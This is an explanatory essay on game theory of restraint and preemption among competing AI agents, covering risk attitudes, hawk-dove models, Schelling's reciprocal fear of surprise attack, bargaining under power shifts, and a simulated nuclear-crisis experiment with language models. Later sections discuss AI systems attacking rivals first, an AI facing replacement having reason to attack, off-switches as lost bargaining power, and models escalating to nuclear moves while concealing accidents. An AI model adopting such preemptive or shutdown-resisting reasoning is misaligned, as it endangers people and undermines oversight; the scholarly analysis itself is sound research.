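# Restraint and Preemption among Competing AI Agents: Selection, Equilibria and Attitudes to Risk

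## What restraint, preemption and selection mean

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions over many steps toward a goal someone has given it. Firms now run such agents alongside other firms' agents, which have different goals because they have different owners. Suppose two manufacturers each put an agent in charge of buying a scarce component from the same supplier. Each agent can order parts as its factory needs them, or buy the supplier's entire stock at once and leave the other with none.

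Restraint means declining an available move that would gain an advantage by harming, undercutting or outrunning a rival. For example, an agent shows restraint if it could buy all the stock in a warehouse but leaves some for a competitor. Preemption means acting against a rival first because the rival may act first. Buying all the stock is preemptive if the agent does it because the competitor might otherwise buy it first, but merely aggressive if the agent does it to starve the competitor.

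Asking which of these dispositions competition rewards combines two questions. The first, which game theory studies, is what a rational agent would do given its goal and its beliefs about its rival. The second is which kind of agent becomes common if people copy some agents and retire others, and this is the subject of evolutionary game theory. The two fields share so much notation that the questions are easy to confuse, but the answers can differ, because an agent can be very successful at its own goal and still disappear if nobody copies it.

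### Attitudes to risk

Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, u, which assigns a value to every amount of money. They assume that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure sum and a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing, which is worth 50 on average. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral and values the flip the same as a sure 50. If u(x) = √x, the agent is risk-averse. The flip then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as a sure 25, so the agent prefers any sure sum above 25 to the flip. The 25 is called the certainty equivalent, and the average minus the certainty equivalent, here also 25, is the risk premium. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) uses the risk premium to measure risk aversion. If u(x) = x², the agent is risk-seeking and won't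 give up the flip for less than about 71.

These agents differ only in how their utility curves bend. The standard measure of the bend is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x). Crawford (1991) states in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* that if agent A's coefficient is at least as high as agent B's at every amount, then A's certainty equivalent for a gamble is never higher than B's.

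Risk aversion is defined without reference to a rival, and readiness to strike first is a separate trait. Whether a risk-averse agent is less likely to strike first depends on whether striking or waiting is riskier.

### A game with two equilibria

In this game, two agents each choose whether to hold back or strike, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row, measured by that agent's own objective. The same table gives the rival's payoffs, with the rival's choice as the row.

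| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In one, both hold back, and an agent that switches to striking lowers its payoff from 10 to 8. In the other, both strike, and an agent that switches to holding back lowers its payoff from 4 to 0. Both agents prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

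Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then earns 10p on average, and striking earns 8p + 4(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3. An agent that is less than two-thirds sure of its rival does better to strike, even though it has no wish to hurt anyone and would earn more in peace. At even odds the comparison is 5 for holding back against 6 for striking, and this makes striking the risk-dominant equilibrium: the one whose strategy is better when the other player is equally likely to play either. (The name misleads a little. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about the other player, whatever one's taste for gambles.)

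If the payoffs are sums of money, each agent's utility curve changes the probability needed to justify holding back. That probability rises from 67% to about 86% for the risk-averse agent with u(x) = √x, and falls to about 31% for the risk-seeking agent with u(x) = x². The risk-averse agent is more inclined to strike in this game because striking guarantees at least 4, while holding back pays either 10 or nothing. If the table listed utilities instead, they would already reflect each agent's attitude to risk, and applying the curve would count it twice.

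### Selection

So far there are only two agents, and neither has descendants, but selection needs a population. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring, so success is heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. None of the principles refers to genes, which is partly why some writers expect natural selection to shape AI agents too. Firms release agents that differ, customers keep some and drop others, and the next batch resembles the ones customers kept.

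The rate at which a type multiplies relative to others is its fitness. For AI agents that means how fast people copy them, fund them or keep them in use. The standard equation for the result is the replicator dynamics:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's fitness given the current mix, and F is the population's average fitness. A strategy that does better than average grows at a rate proportional to its lead and to its current share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes Karl Schlag's result that imitation alone, without births or deaths, can produce the same equation. Each player looks at one other player, chosen at random, and if that player earned more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

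When the equation is applied to the holding and striking game, with payoff as fitness, 2/3 is again the threshold. If more than two-thirds of the population hold back, restraint spreads until everyone holds back. If fewer do, striking takes over. The threshold is now a share of the population rather than a rational agent's degree of confidence about one rival, and it applies whether or not any agent knows it.

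Chance can also affect which equilibrium a population reaches. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which random mutations keep occurring. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, such as this one, the population spends most of its time in the long run at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Our agents would then strike each other and get 4 each, when mutual restraint would give them 10 each. However, in some models where players imitate successful rivals, the population settles on the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

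Biologists ask a narrower question: once a strategy is common, can a rare alternative displace it? A strategy that nothing rare can displace is evolutionarily stable. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to S when it meets T. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S); or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

A rare newcomer meets almost nobody but S, so its success depends first on how well it does against S. If it does exactly as well against S as S does against itself, its rare meetings with its own kind determine whether it spreads. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when both sides play it, but some Nash equilibria fail this tie-break. In the game above, holding back and striking are each stable in a population that already plays that strategy.

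### Hawks and doves

The idea of evolutionary stability became widely known through a puzzle about restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack an opponent that has turned its flank. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) set out to show that limited fighting can benefit the individual animal, whereas the accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species.

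The version that entered the textbooks has two types. Hawks fight until they win or suffer an injury. Doves display, and retreat if the opponent attacks. The prize is worth V, an injury costs C, and C is greater than V. Two hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning, and two doves split the prize. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs to the row type are:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
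| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk averages h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V and a dove averages (1 − h)V/2. Setting the two equal gives h = V/C, which is 40% here. When hawks are at 10%, they average 3.3 against the doves' 1.8, and they multiply. At 70%, they average −0.9 against 0.6, and they decline. Neither type can take over, because each does better than the other when it is rare. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) derived the same share in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* and showed that everyone fights if the prize, V, is greater than the loss from injury, C. They also pointed out that the 40% can mean either that four animals in ten are always hawks or that every animal plays hawk 40% of the time.

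Everyone averages 1.2 at the balance point, but would average 2 in a population of only doves. Selection leads to this worse outcome for everyone because it depends only on which strategy is doing better at the moment.

Rational players in a single contest have more options. Besides both playing hawk with probability 40%, the game has an equilibrium in which one agent strikes and the other yields, and another with the parts reversed. A population cannot use these lopsided equilibria unless its members can tell which part they are in. Give them a cue, however arbitrary, and they can. Maynard Smith and Parker found that once contestants know who discovered the resource and who came late, the rule "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" is stable, and the mixed strategy no longer is. Nobody gets hurt. With each part equally likely, the average payoff goes back up to 2. (The opposite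 rule, under which the latecomer always wins, is just as stable.)

The game also reverses the earlier lesson about risk. At the 40% balance, a hawk gains 4 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2, while a dove gets 2 or nothing. The averages are equal, but the hawk's payoffs vary far more, so a risk-averse agent would play dove.

In their own experiment, Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies and ran 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing. A win scored 60 points, a serious injury scored −100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of injuring the opponent. The best strategy was Retaliator, which fights by convention unless attacked and then hits back. It is a conditional strategy, meaning that its next move depends on what the rival did before. In a population of Retaliators, another Retaliator averages 29.0 points and a Hawk averages −18.1.

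A type called Mouse, which never uses a dangerous move, also averages 29.0 there. Because Retaliators and Mice do equally well in each other's company, the share of Mice can drift upward, and Retaliator isn't quite stable under the strict tie-break. Once Mice pass 7% of the population, a more predatory type replaces Retaliator as the most common. This type occasionally attacks unprovoked and presses on if the victim doesn't respond, so Mice help it spread even though they do no direct harm to their neighbours.

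Restraint in these simulations also depended on the assumed probabilities and payoffs. Maynard Smith and Price wrote that raising the chance of injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90% would favor "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make Hawk stable, since an opponent disabled by the first blow can't retaliate. Making the penalty for retreat equal to that for serious injury has the same effect, and would describe an animal that fights only one battle in its life and stands to lose everything in it. Even with the original values, Retaliator was not the only possible end point. Maynard Smith and Parker report a later finding by Gale and Eaves that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies (who attack but run from anyone who fights back) is also stable, and which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

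### Payoff, fitness and engineered agents

Maynard Smith and Parker could define an animal's payoff as the change in its expected number of offspring, but for AI agents payoff and fitness are different quantities. The purchasing agent's payoff is parts in the warehouse, while its fitness depends on whether its owner renews the licence and whether other firms buy the same product. Equating payoff with fitness can fail even in biology. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out that the replicator dynamics assume the game is the only source of differences in fitness. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which exploiting the other player always gives a player the higher payoff, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperators normally die out in this game, but in the example they survive alongside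 exploiters once their growth rate outside the game is more than 25% higher than the exploiters'. An AI agent that loses most of its contests could likewise persist because it is cheap to run or because customers trust it.

The gap can also work against restraint. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that conflict-prone traits may spread if people select systems by their performance relative to other agents. In the holding and striking game, suppose a developer keeps whichever agent finishes furthest ahead of its opponent. A striker that meets a holder wins 8 to 0, and two agents of the same type draw. Striking then scores better than holding against either type, so the peaceful equilibrium disappears even though the agents' own payoffs haven't changed.

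Selection among AI agents differs from biological selection mainly because people do the selecting. Hammond and colleagues note that developers, users and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban. These people can in principle decide for reasons unrelated to which agents win. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish selection from competition, which can be fierce even among agents that never change. Two fixed trading programs may compete for every deal for years without either type becoming more common.

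Inheritance is simpler in software than in animals, because a copied agent is identical to the original, whereas sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Maynard Smith and Parker could prove that their stability conditions were both necessary and sufficient only for strategies that reproduce intact, so in this respect the theory fits programs better than sexually reproducing animals. It fits programs less well on variation. The replicator dynamics cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is playing, and the models that do allow new strategies mostly introduce them by chance. A developer, however, can study a population of restrained agents and build one designed to exploit it, or rewrite a whole product line overnight. Hammond and colleagues leave open which evolutionary concepts carry over to AI unchanged.

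Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply the equation to language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents built on Kimi K2 play by writing programs that their opponents could read. Some agents had instructions simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how each type scored against each other type and fed the averages into the replicator dynamics. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. With the same model and instructions, in a game about collecting coins on a grid, where taking the opponent's coins makes the opponent lose points, the plain score-maximizers drove out both other types from every starting mix. The analysis used score as the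 measure of fitness, so the results describe only what would happen if people copied agents in proportion to their scores.

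## Two agents that can each strike first

Two agents can end up fighting even though both would prefer peace, because each fears that the other will attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued in 1980). In one of his examples, an armed householder meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each might do so for fear that the other will.

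The holding and striking game from the previous section has the same structure. Here it is with slightly different payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0 |
| Strike | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Let q be the probability that the rival strikes. Holding back earns 1 − q on average, and striking earns 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q. The two are equal at q = 0.4, so an agent that cares only about its average payoff strikes if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to strike.

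Schelling expressed this kind of threshold as a comparison between two mistakes. An agent that strikes a peaceful rival loses 0.2, because it gets 0.8 instead of 1. An agent that holds back against an attacker loses 0.3. Striking is best when the odds of an attack are higher than the ratio of these losses, 0.2 to 0.3, which is again a probability above 40%. Anything that reduces the loss from a needless strike, or increases the loss from being caught unprepared, lowers the threshold.

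### Risk aversion can push either way

With these payoffs, as in the earlier game, a risk-averse agent is more willing to strike than a risk-neutral one, because striking guarantees it a positive payoff. If its utility is the square root of its payoff, holding back is worth 1 − q and striking is worth about 0.89(1 − q) + 0.55q, so the value of q above which it strikes falls from 40% to about 16%.

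Now suppose a strike can fail. The striker competes for a prize of 2, which it wins with probability 0.4 if it strikes alone and 0.15 if both strike. Otherwise it gets nothing. The average payoffs are still 0.8 and 0.3, so a risk-neutral agent's threshold for striking stays at 40%. The risk-averse agent, whose utility is the square root of its payoff, gets a utility of only 1.41 from the prize, so a lone strike is now worth about 0.57 to it and a mutual one 0.21. Its threshold rises to about 67%. The table adds a risk-seeking agent, whose utility is the square of its payoff.

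| Attitude to risk | Threshold if strikes have sure outcomes | Threshold if strikes are gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (√x) | 16% | 67% |
| Risk-neutral (x) | 40% | 40% |
| Risk-seeking (x²) | 80% | 0% (always strikes) |

The effect of risk aversion therefore depends on the kind of strike available. A purchasing agent that buys up a supplier's stock gets the parts for certain, whereas an agent that tries to break into a rival's servers may get nothing. A developer who wants risk aversion to produce restraint has to make holding back the safer option. The payments in a proposal discussed near the end are meant to do this.

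### Does fear feed on itself?

In the burglar story, mutual suspicion may be another reason to shoot. The householder may suspect that the burglar is violent, that the burglar suspects the householder of being violent, that the burglar suspects the householder of suspecting this, and so on. If every layer makes an attack somewhat more likely, a small initial suspicion could grow until both shoot.

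Schelling found that this doesn't happen between players who calculate their best move and know the basic risks. He gave each player a fixed probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether from irrationality, a misjudged payoff or an accident, and assumed that both players knew both probabilities. In his example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5, so attacking is the better choice if the other player is more than 50% likely to attack. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.64 and a deliberate attack 0.4, so neither attacks deliberately and each player's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% for each, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.04 and a deliberate attack 0.1, so both attack.

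If only one of them is at 80%, the more reliable player attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too. Extra layers of suspicion never matter, because either one player's basic risk is already enough to justify an attack or nobody attacks on purpose.

Giving the players many turns doesn't change this all-or-nothing result, although small risks add up. A rival with a 5% chance of attacking irrationally at each turn has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten turns. If the accumulated risk is high enough, whoever moves first attacks immediately.

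Schelling also imagined a nervous householder, whose fear makes him more likely to shoot but doesn't settle whether he will. The burglar notices, becomes more nervous, and frightens the householder further. Suppose that each one's probability of shooting is 10% plus half of the other's. Both probabilities then rise to 20%. If the fraction is four-fifths instead of half, they rise to 50%. Language models may resemble the nervous householder more than the calculating one, since they usually produce text by sampling from a probability distribution, and an alarming message can make an attack more likely without making it certain. Researchers have looked for this kind of escalation by putting language models in charge of simulated nuclear powers.

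Even calculating players can fall into the spiral if they rely on imperfect warnings. Suppose two companies have security agents that automatically retaliate when they detect an intrusion. A more sensitive detector misses fewer real attacks but triggers more retaliation for attacks that never happened. When one company thinks an attack has become more likely, its best response is usually to make its detector more sensitive. That raises the chance that it will strike by mistake, which gives the other company a reason to do the same. Both would be better off if both detectors were less sensitive, but neither company gains by changing only its own.

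An agreement to turn the detectors down would be hard to enforce, because neither company can see the other's settings. Schelling therefore favoured changes that a rival can observe. An agent can visibly give up its ability to attack by surprise, which weakens it in a fight but gives the rival less reason to strike early. It can also pay for the rival to have a better warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. These remedies are less attractive when others might attack, because an agent that weakens its defences against one rival may weaken them against all.

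### Learning with occasional mistakes

Agents that meet many rivals can react to what the others do without reasoning about anyone's fears. Suppose 100 agents all hold back. From time to time an agent reconsiders and switches to whatever does best against the current mix, but occasionally one makes a mistake. If only a few strike by mistake, they soon go back to holding back. But if about 40 do so before they can correct themselves, striking becomes the best reply and the rest follow. Once all of them are striking, about 60 would have to hold back by mistake to restore peace.

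When mistakes are rare, 40 of them are far more likely to coincide than 60. In the long run the population therefore spends nearly all its time striking, which is why the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the result of Kandori, Mailath and Rob described earlier. Young (1993) showed in *The Evolution of Conventions* that agents need very little knowledge for one equilibrium to prevail. Each agent picks its best reply to an incomplete record of past play and sometimes errs, yet the group typically plays a single equilibrium almost all the time. Economists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

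This is a strong argument that restraint won't last, but it concerns the very long run. If each agent errs 1% of the time, the chance that four or more agents out of ten err in the same round is about two in a million. The chance that 40 or more out of 100 do is less than one in 10⁵⁰. A large population that starts out peaceful could stay peaceful for far longer than anyone would keep those agents in use. The argument is more relevant to small groups, or to agents that make the same mistake at once because they run on the same model.

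In these models, the same agents remain and change their choices, so an agent's own utility determines what it learns to do. Selection by average payoff can instead favor holding. If a quarter of the population strikes, for example, holders average 0.75 and strikers 0.675. The risk-averse agent with the 16% threshold strikes in this case, giving up some average payoff for safety, so people who copied the agents with the highest averages would make fewer copies of it.

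### When populations differ in their attitude to risk

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, put attitudes to risk into these learning models. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the agent is risk-seeking, and a negative β makes it risk-averse. As β approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average.

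Some games have one equilibrium that is better for everyone and another whose action has a better worst-case outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that these games have a critical value of β. In the long run, a large population with β above this value settles on the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and one with β below it settles on the safer equilibrium. This holds whether agents make all mistakes equally often or make worse mistakes less often, though the critical value can differ between the two cases.

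In the game at the start of this section, the critical value is about 0.54 if all mistakes are equally likely. An agent at that value is only mildly risk-seeking, since it values an even chance of 1 or nothing at about 0.57. More risk-seeking populations learn restraint, while risk-neutral and risk-averse populations learn to strike.

That result depends on strikes having sure outcomes. With the gamble for a prize of 2, the same formula gives the opposite pattern. Restraint prevails in the long run if β is below about −0.2, and mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in a population with β above about 0.41. A developer who applied the theorem without checking how risky a strike is could change the agents' attitude to risk in the wrong direction and make them more aggressive.

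Mohammadi and colleagues also studied two populations whose agents meet only members of the other population, and which may have different attitudes to risk. The first population earned 7 in its preferred equilibrium and 4 in the other, and it could guarantee itself 4 by playing safe. The second population preferred the other equilibrium. They ran 250 simulations at each setting, with 100 agents in each population, and found that the more risk-seeking the first population was, the more often play ended at the equilibrium it preferred. The point at which the outcome switched from one equilibrium to the other also depended on the second population's attitude to risk.

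For large populations of equal size that make all mistakes equally often, the formulas imply that mutual restraint is the long-run outcome of the striking game if the two populations' strike thresholds add up to more than 100%. Suppose that a risk-neutral population with a threshold of 40% faces a risk-seeking one with a threshold of 70%. Mutual restraint breaks down if 40% of the risk-seekers strike by mistake, because the risk-neutral agents then strike too. Mutual striking breaks down more easily, because the risk-seekers stop as soon as 30% of the risk-neutral agents hold back by mistake, so mutual restraint prevails. But if the risk-neutral agents face the risk-averse population with the 16% threshold, the sum is only 56%, and both populations end up striking.

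If the equilibrium with the higher payoffs is also the safer one, both populations settle on it whatever their attitudes to risk. Restraint would meet both conditions here only if an agent that attacked a peaceful rival ended up no better off than its victim. Reliable retaliation could bring that about.

### Weapons, protection and the two motives for attack

Retaliation and weapons each affect more than one payoff. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) distinguishes two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is the gain from attacking an opponent that is attacking anyway. In the paper's model, two groups decide in every period whether to stay peaceful, and a single attack ends the peace for good. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can sustain it whenever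 neither has a predatory motive. The harm a group would suffer if caught unprepared makes no difference, because neither group expects an attack.

They then let each group make its own very accurate estimate of the value of peace. The two estimates differ slightly, so neither group can be certain what the other will do. Peace now survives only if it is risk-dominant, even as the errors in the estimates shrink toward zero. In the game above, an agent loses 0.2 by attacking a peaceful rival and gains 0.3 by attacking an aggressive one, so peace is not risk-dominant. It is an equilibrium when everyone knows the payoffs, but not when the agents rely on these slightly different estimates.

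One reply comes from Schelling, who wrote that if the two sides can communicate and check each other's understanding, they can reach an informal agreement that leaves neither with an incentive to cheat. Software agents may find this easier than governments do, particularly if they can read each other's programs, as the Kimi K2 agents in the previous section could.

The doubt also changes the effect of weapons. Suppose that moderately destructive weapons lower the payoff from a surprise attack from 0.8 to 0.75, from mutual attack to 0.25, and from being surprised to −0.2. The strike threshold then falls from 40% to about 36%, because the greater harm of being caught unprepared outweighs the lower payoff from attacking a peaceful rival. If much more destructive weapons lower the three payoffs to 0.1, −0.9 and −1, the threshold rises to 90%. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this difference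 as a possible reason why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars.

Unequal strength can help keep the peace for a similar reason. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by attacking first, but the weaker side still needs enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable. A promise to rescue the victim also becomes more useful once there is private doubt. If outside help raised the payoff from being surprised from 0 to 0.15 and changed nothing else, the threshold in the original game would rise from 40% to 57%, and restraint would become risk-dominant. In practice, though, a rescue may also spare the attacker a long war, which makes attacking more tempting.

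Purely defensive weapons present a similar difficulty. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out in separate work that such weapons limit retaliation, so if only one agent acquires them, it may become more willing to attack.

Fear of an attack can make an agent more or less aggressive. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) reports that expecting an attack encourages an agent to attack when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it encourages the agent to back down, as doves do when they meet hawks.

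### Leaders and laggards

So far the two agents have had equal chances to strike. In a draft paper on whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that reach dangerous capabilities at different times. They assume that all systems develop at the same pace once they exist, and that an attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't finished preparing its defence. The outcome then depends entirely on three durations: the attack time, the defence time, and the lag between the first system and the second.

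The leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

and the laggard's attack succeeds if

attack time + lag < defence time.

For example, suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes six. If the leader starts five days before the laggard, its attack succeeds, because the laggard's defence isn't ready until day eleven. If it starts three days before, the defence is ready on day nine and the attack fails. The laggard's own attack can succeed only if the leader's defence takes longer to prepare than the lag and the laggard's attack combined.

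Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assign probabilities to the durations. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 days and the defence 3 days, with small variations around each, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30 days, with the defence still at 3, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

They argue that attack may well take less time than defence, at least when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired a different flaw from the one the attacker found is 95%. If both sides invest much more, the advantage can pass to the defender, because the attacker has nothing to exploit once the defender has found and repaired every flaw.

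Whether the leader should attack depends on how it values the possible outcomes as well as on its chance of winning. Suppose that victory is worth 10 to the leader, peaceful coexistence 4 and a failed attack 3. The leader should then attack if its chance of success is above about 14%. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −10, the threshold rises to 70%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than coexistence, because a surviving rival may interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. That conclusion depends heavily on coexistence being worth so little. A leader that gains a lot from trade with its rival, or whose goals the rival doesn't obstruct, has much less reason to attack.

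The leader also has to know that it is ahead. A laggard that prepares an attack instead of a defence risks being disabled before it is ready. An agent that can't tell which position it is in should therefore lean toward defence, which protects it without harming anyone. Having more rivals also favours defence. If an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 59% chance of defeating all of five rivals, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks.

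### Bargaining, private information and power shifts

Fighting also wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. Political scientists therefore ask why wars happen at all, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies their bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. In one example, two sides dispute resources worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. A rational agent that expects to win a fight may still do better by using its strength to negotiate.

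Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chances at 60%, each demands at least 0.48, and a deal is still possible. If each is 70% confident, each demands at least 0.56, and no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreement likely between humans and AI systems because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and each side has an incentive to bluff. He acknowledges that uncertainty alone wouldn't cause war if both sides were uncertain in the same way, but he expects humans and AI systems to analyse evidence differently. Two AI agents built on similar models might disagree less. Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of capabilities, war games, and research into how AI systems make decisions.

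Once a fight has begun, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein describes this as another game with two equilibria, mutual limited war, which gives each side a payoff of 0.4, and mutual total war, which gives each side 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

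Human armies have often found limits that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a river, a border or the ban on poison gas. Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein fears that focal points will be missing between humans and AI systems, which may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return. This worry applies less to two AI agents, since both depend on data centres and each can offer not to attack the other's.

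Restraint is hardest to sustain when power is shifting from one agent to the other. Suppose that two agents divide resources worth 1 today and another 1 next year. The older agent has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance next year. A war today would destroy a fifth of both years' resources and give the winner the rest, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to the older agent and 0.16 to the newer one. Both would do better if the older agent took everything today and half next year, which would give them 1.5 and 0.5. But next year the newer agent could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept half. The older agent can therefore count on at most 1 today and 0.28 next year. That total of 1.28 is less than 1.44, so it does better to attack now. A newer agent that foresees the attack may try to strike even earlier.

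An agent that expects to be replaced by a more capable successor with different goals is in the same position as the older agent. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect abrupt shifts in AI: developers keep adding computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. He also notes that some compromises would shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and humans who let a system improve itself weaken their own position.

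But a decline in power isn't enough to justify an attack. If the older agent's chance of winning falls only from 90% to 70%, it can still secure at least 0.56 next year by fighting, so a deal that gives it everything today is worth at least 1.56, more than war. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational states can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, and recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

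A binding contract would remove the problem even when the shift is sudden, because the newer agent could commit to the even split next year. In the example, both agents would want to sign it, but the older agent would gain only 0.06 compared with war, so it would sign only if it were almost certain that someone would enforce the contract after the newer agent became stronger.

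## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike the agents in the previous section, which choose by comparing payoffs, language models choose by producing text, so only experiments can show how they behave in a crisis. In the most detailed experiment so far, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

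### The rules

On every turn, each model chose one of 30 moves, arranged as a ladder that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw each move's name and description, but not the number assigned to its severity.

| Severity | Moves |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the starting lines |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear moves, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
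| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy the rival's cities |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Before moving, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides did this at the same time, and each learned the other's announcement and move only after the turn.

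The side with the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game. But fighting wore down both sides' forces, and if both chose strategic nuclear war at once, they destroyed each other. Any move at 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of jumping one to three rungs up the ladder by accident. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, and no model ever told its rival, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

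Under these rules, a model automatically loses territory if it holds back while its rival escalates. Threats against cities also gained little territory until one side crossed the 450 mark, which gave both sides a reason to cross it.

### Wins and nuclear thresholds

The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two, and how often its most severe move in a game reached each of three thresholds. The percentages cover 14 appearances per model, because a game against itself counts as two appearances.

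| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline | All games | Reached 450 | Reached 850 | Reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a severity of 450 or higher. Payne describes this as near-universal use of tactical nuclear weapons, which is a little too strong, because a threat to destroy cities has a severity of 850 and so passes 450 without anyone firing a weapon.

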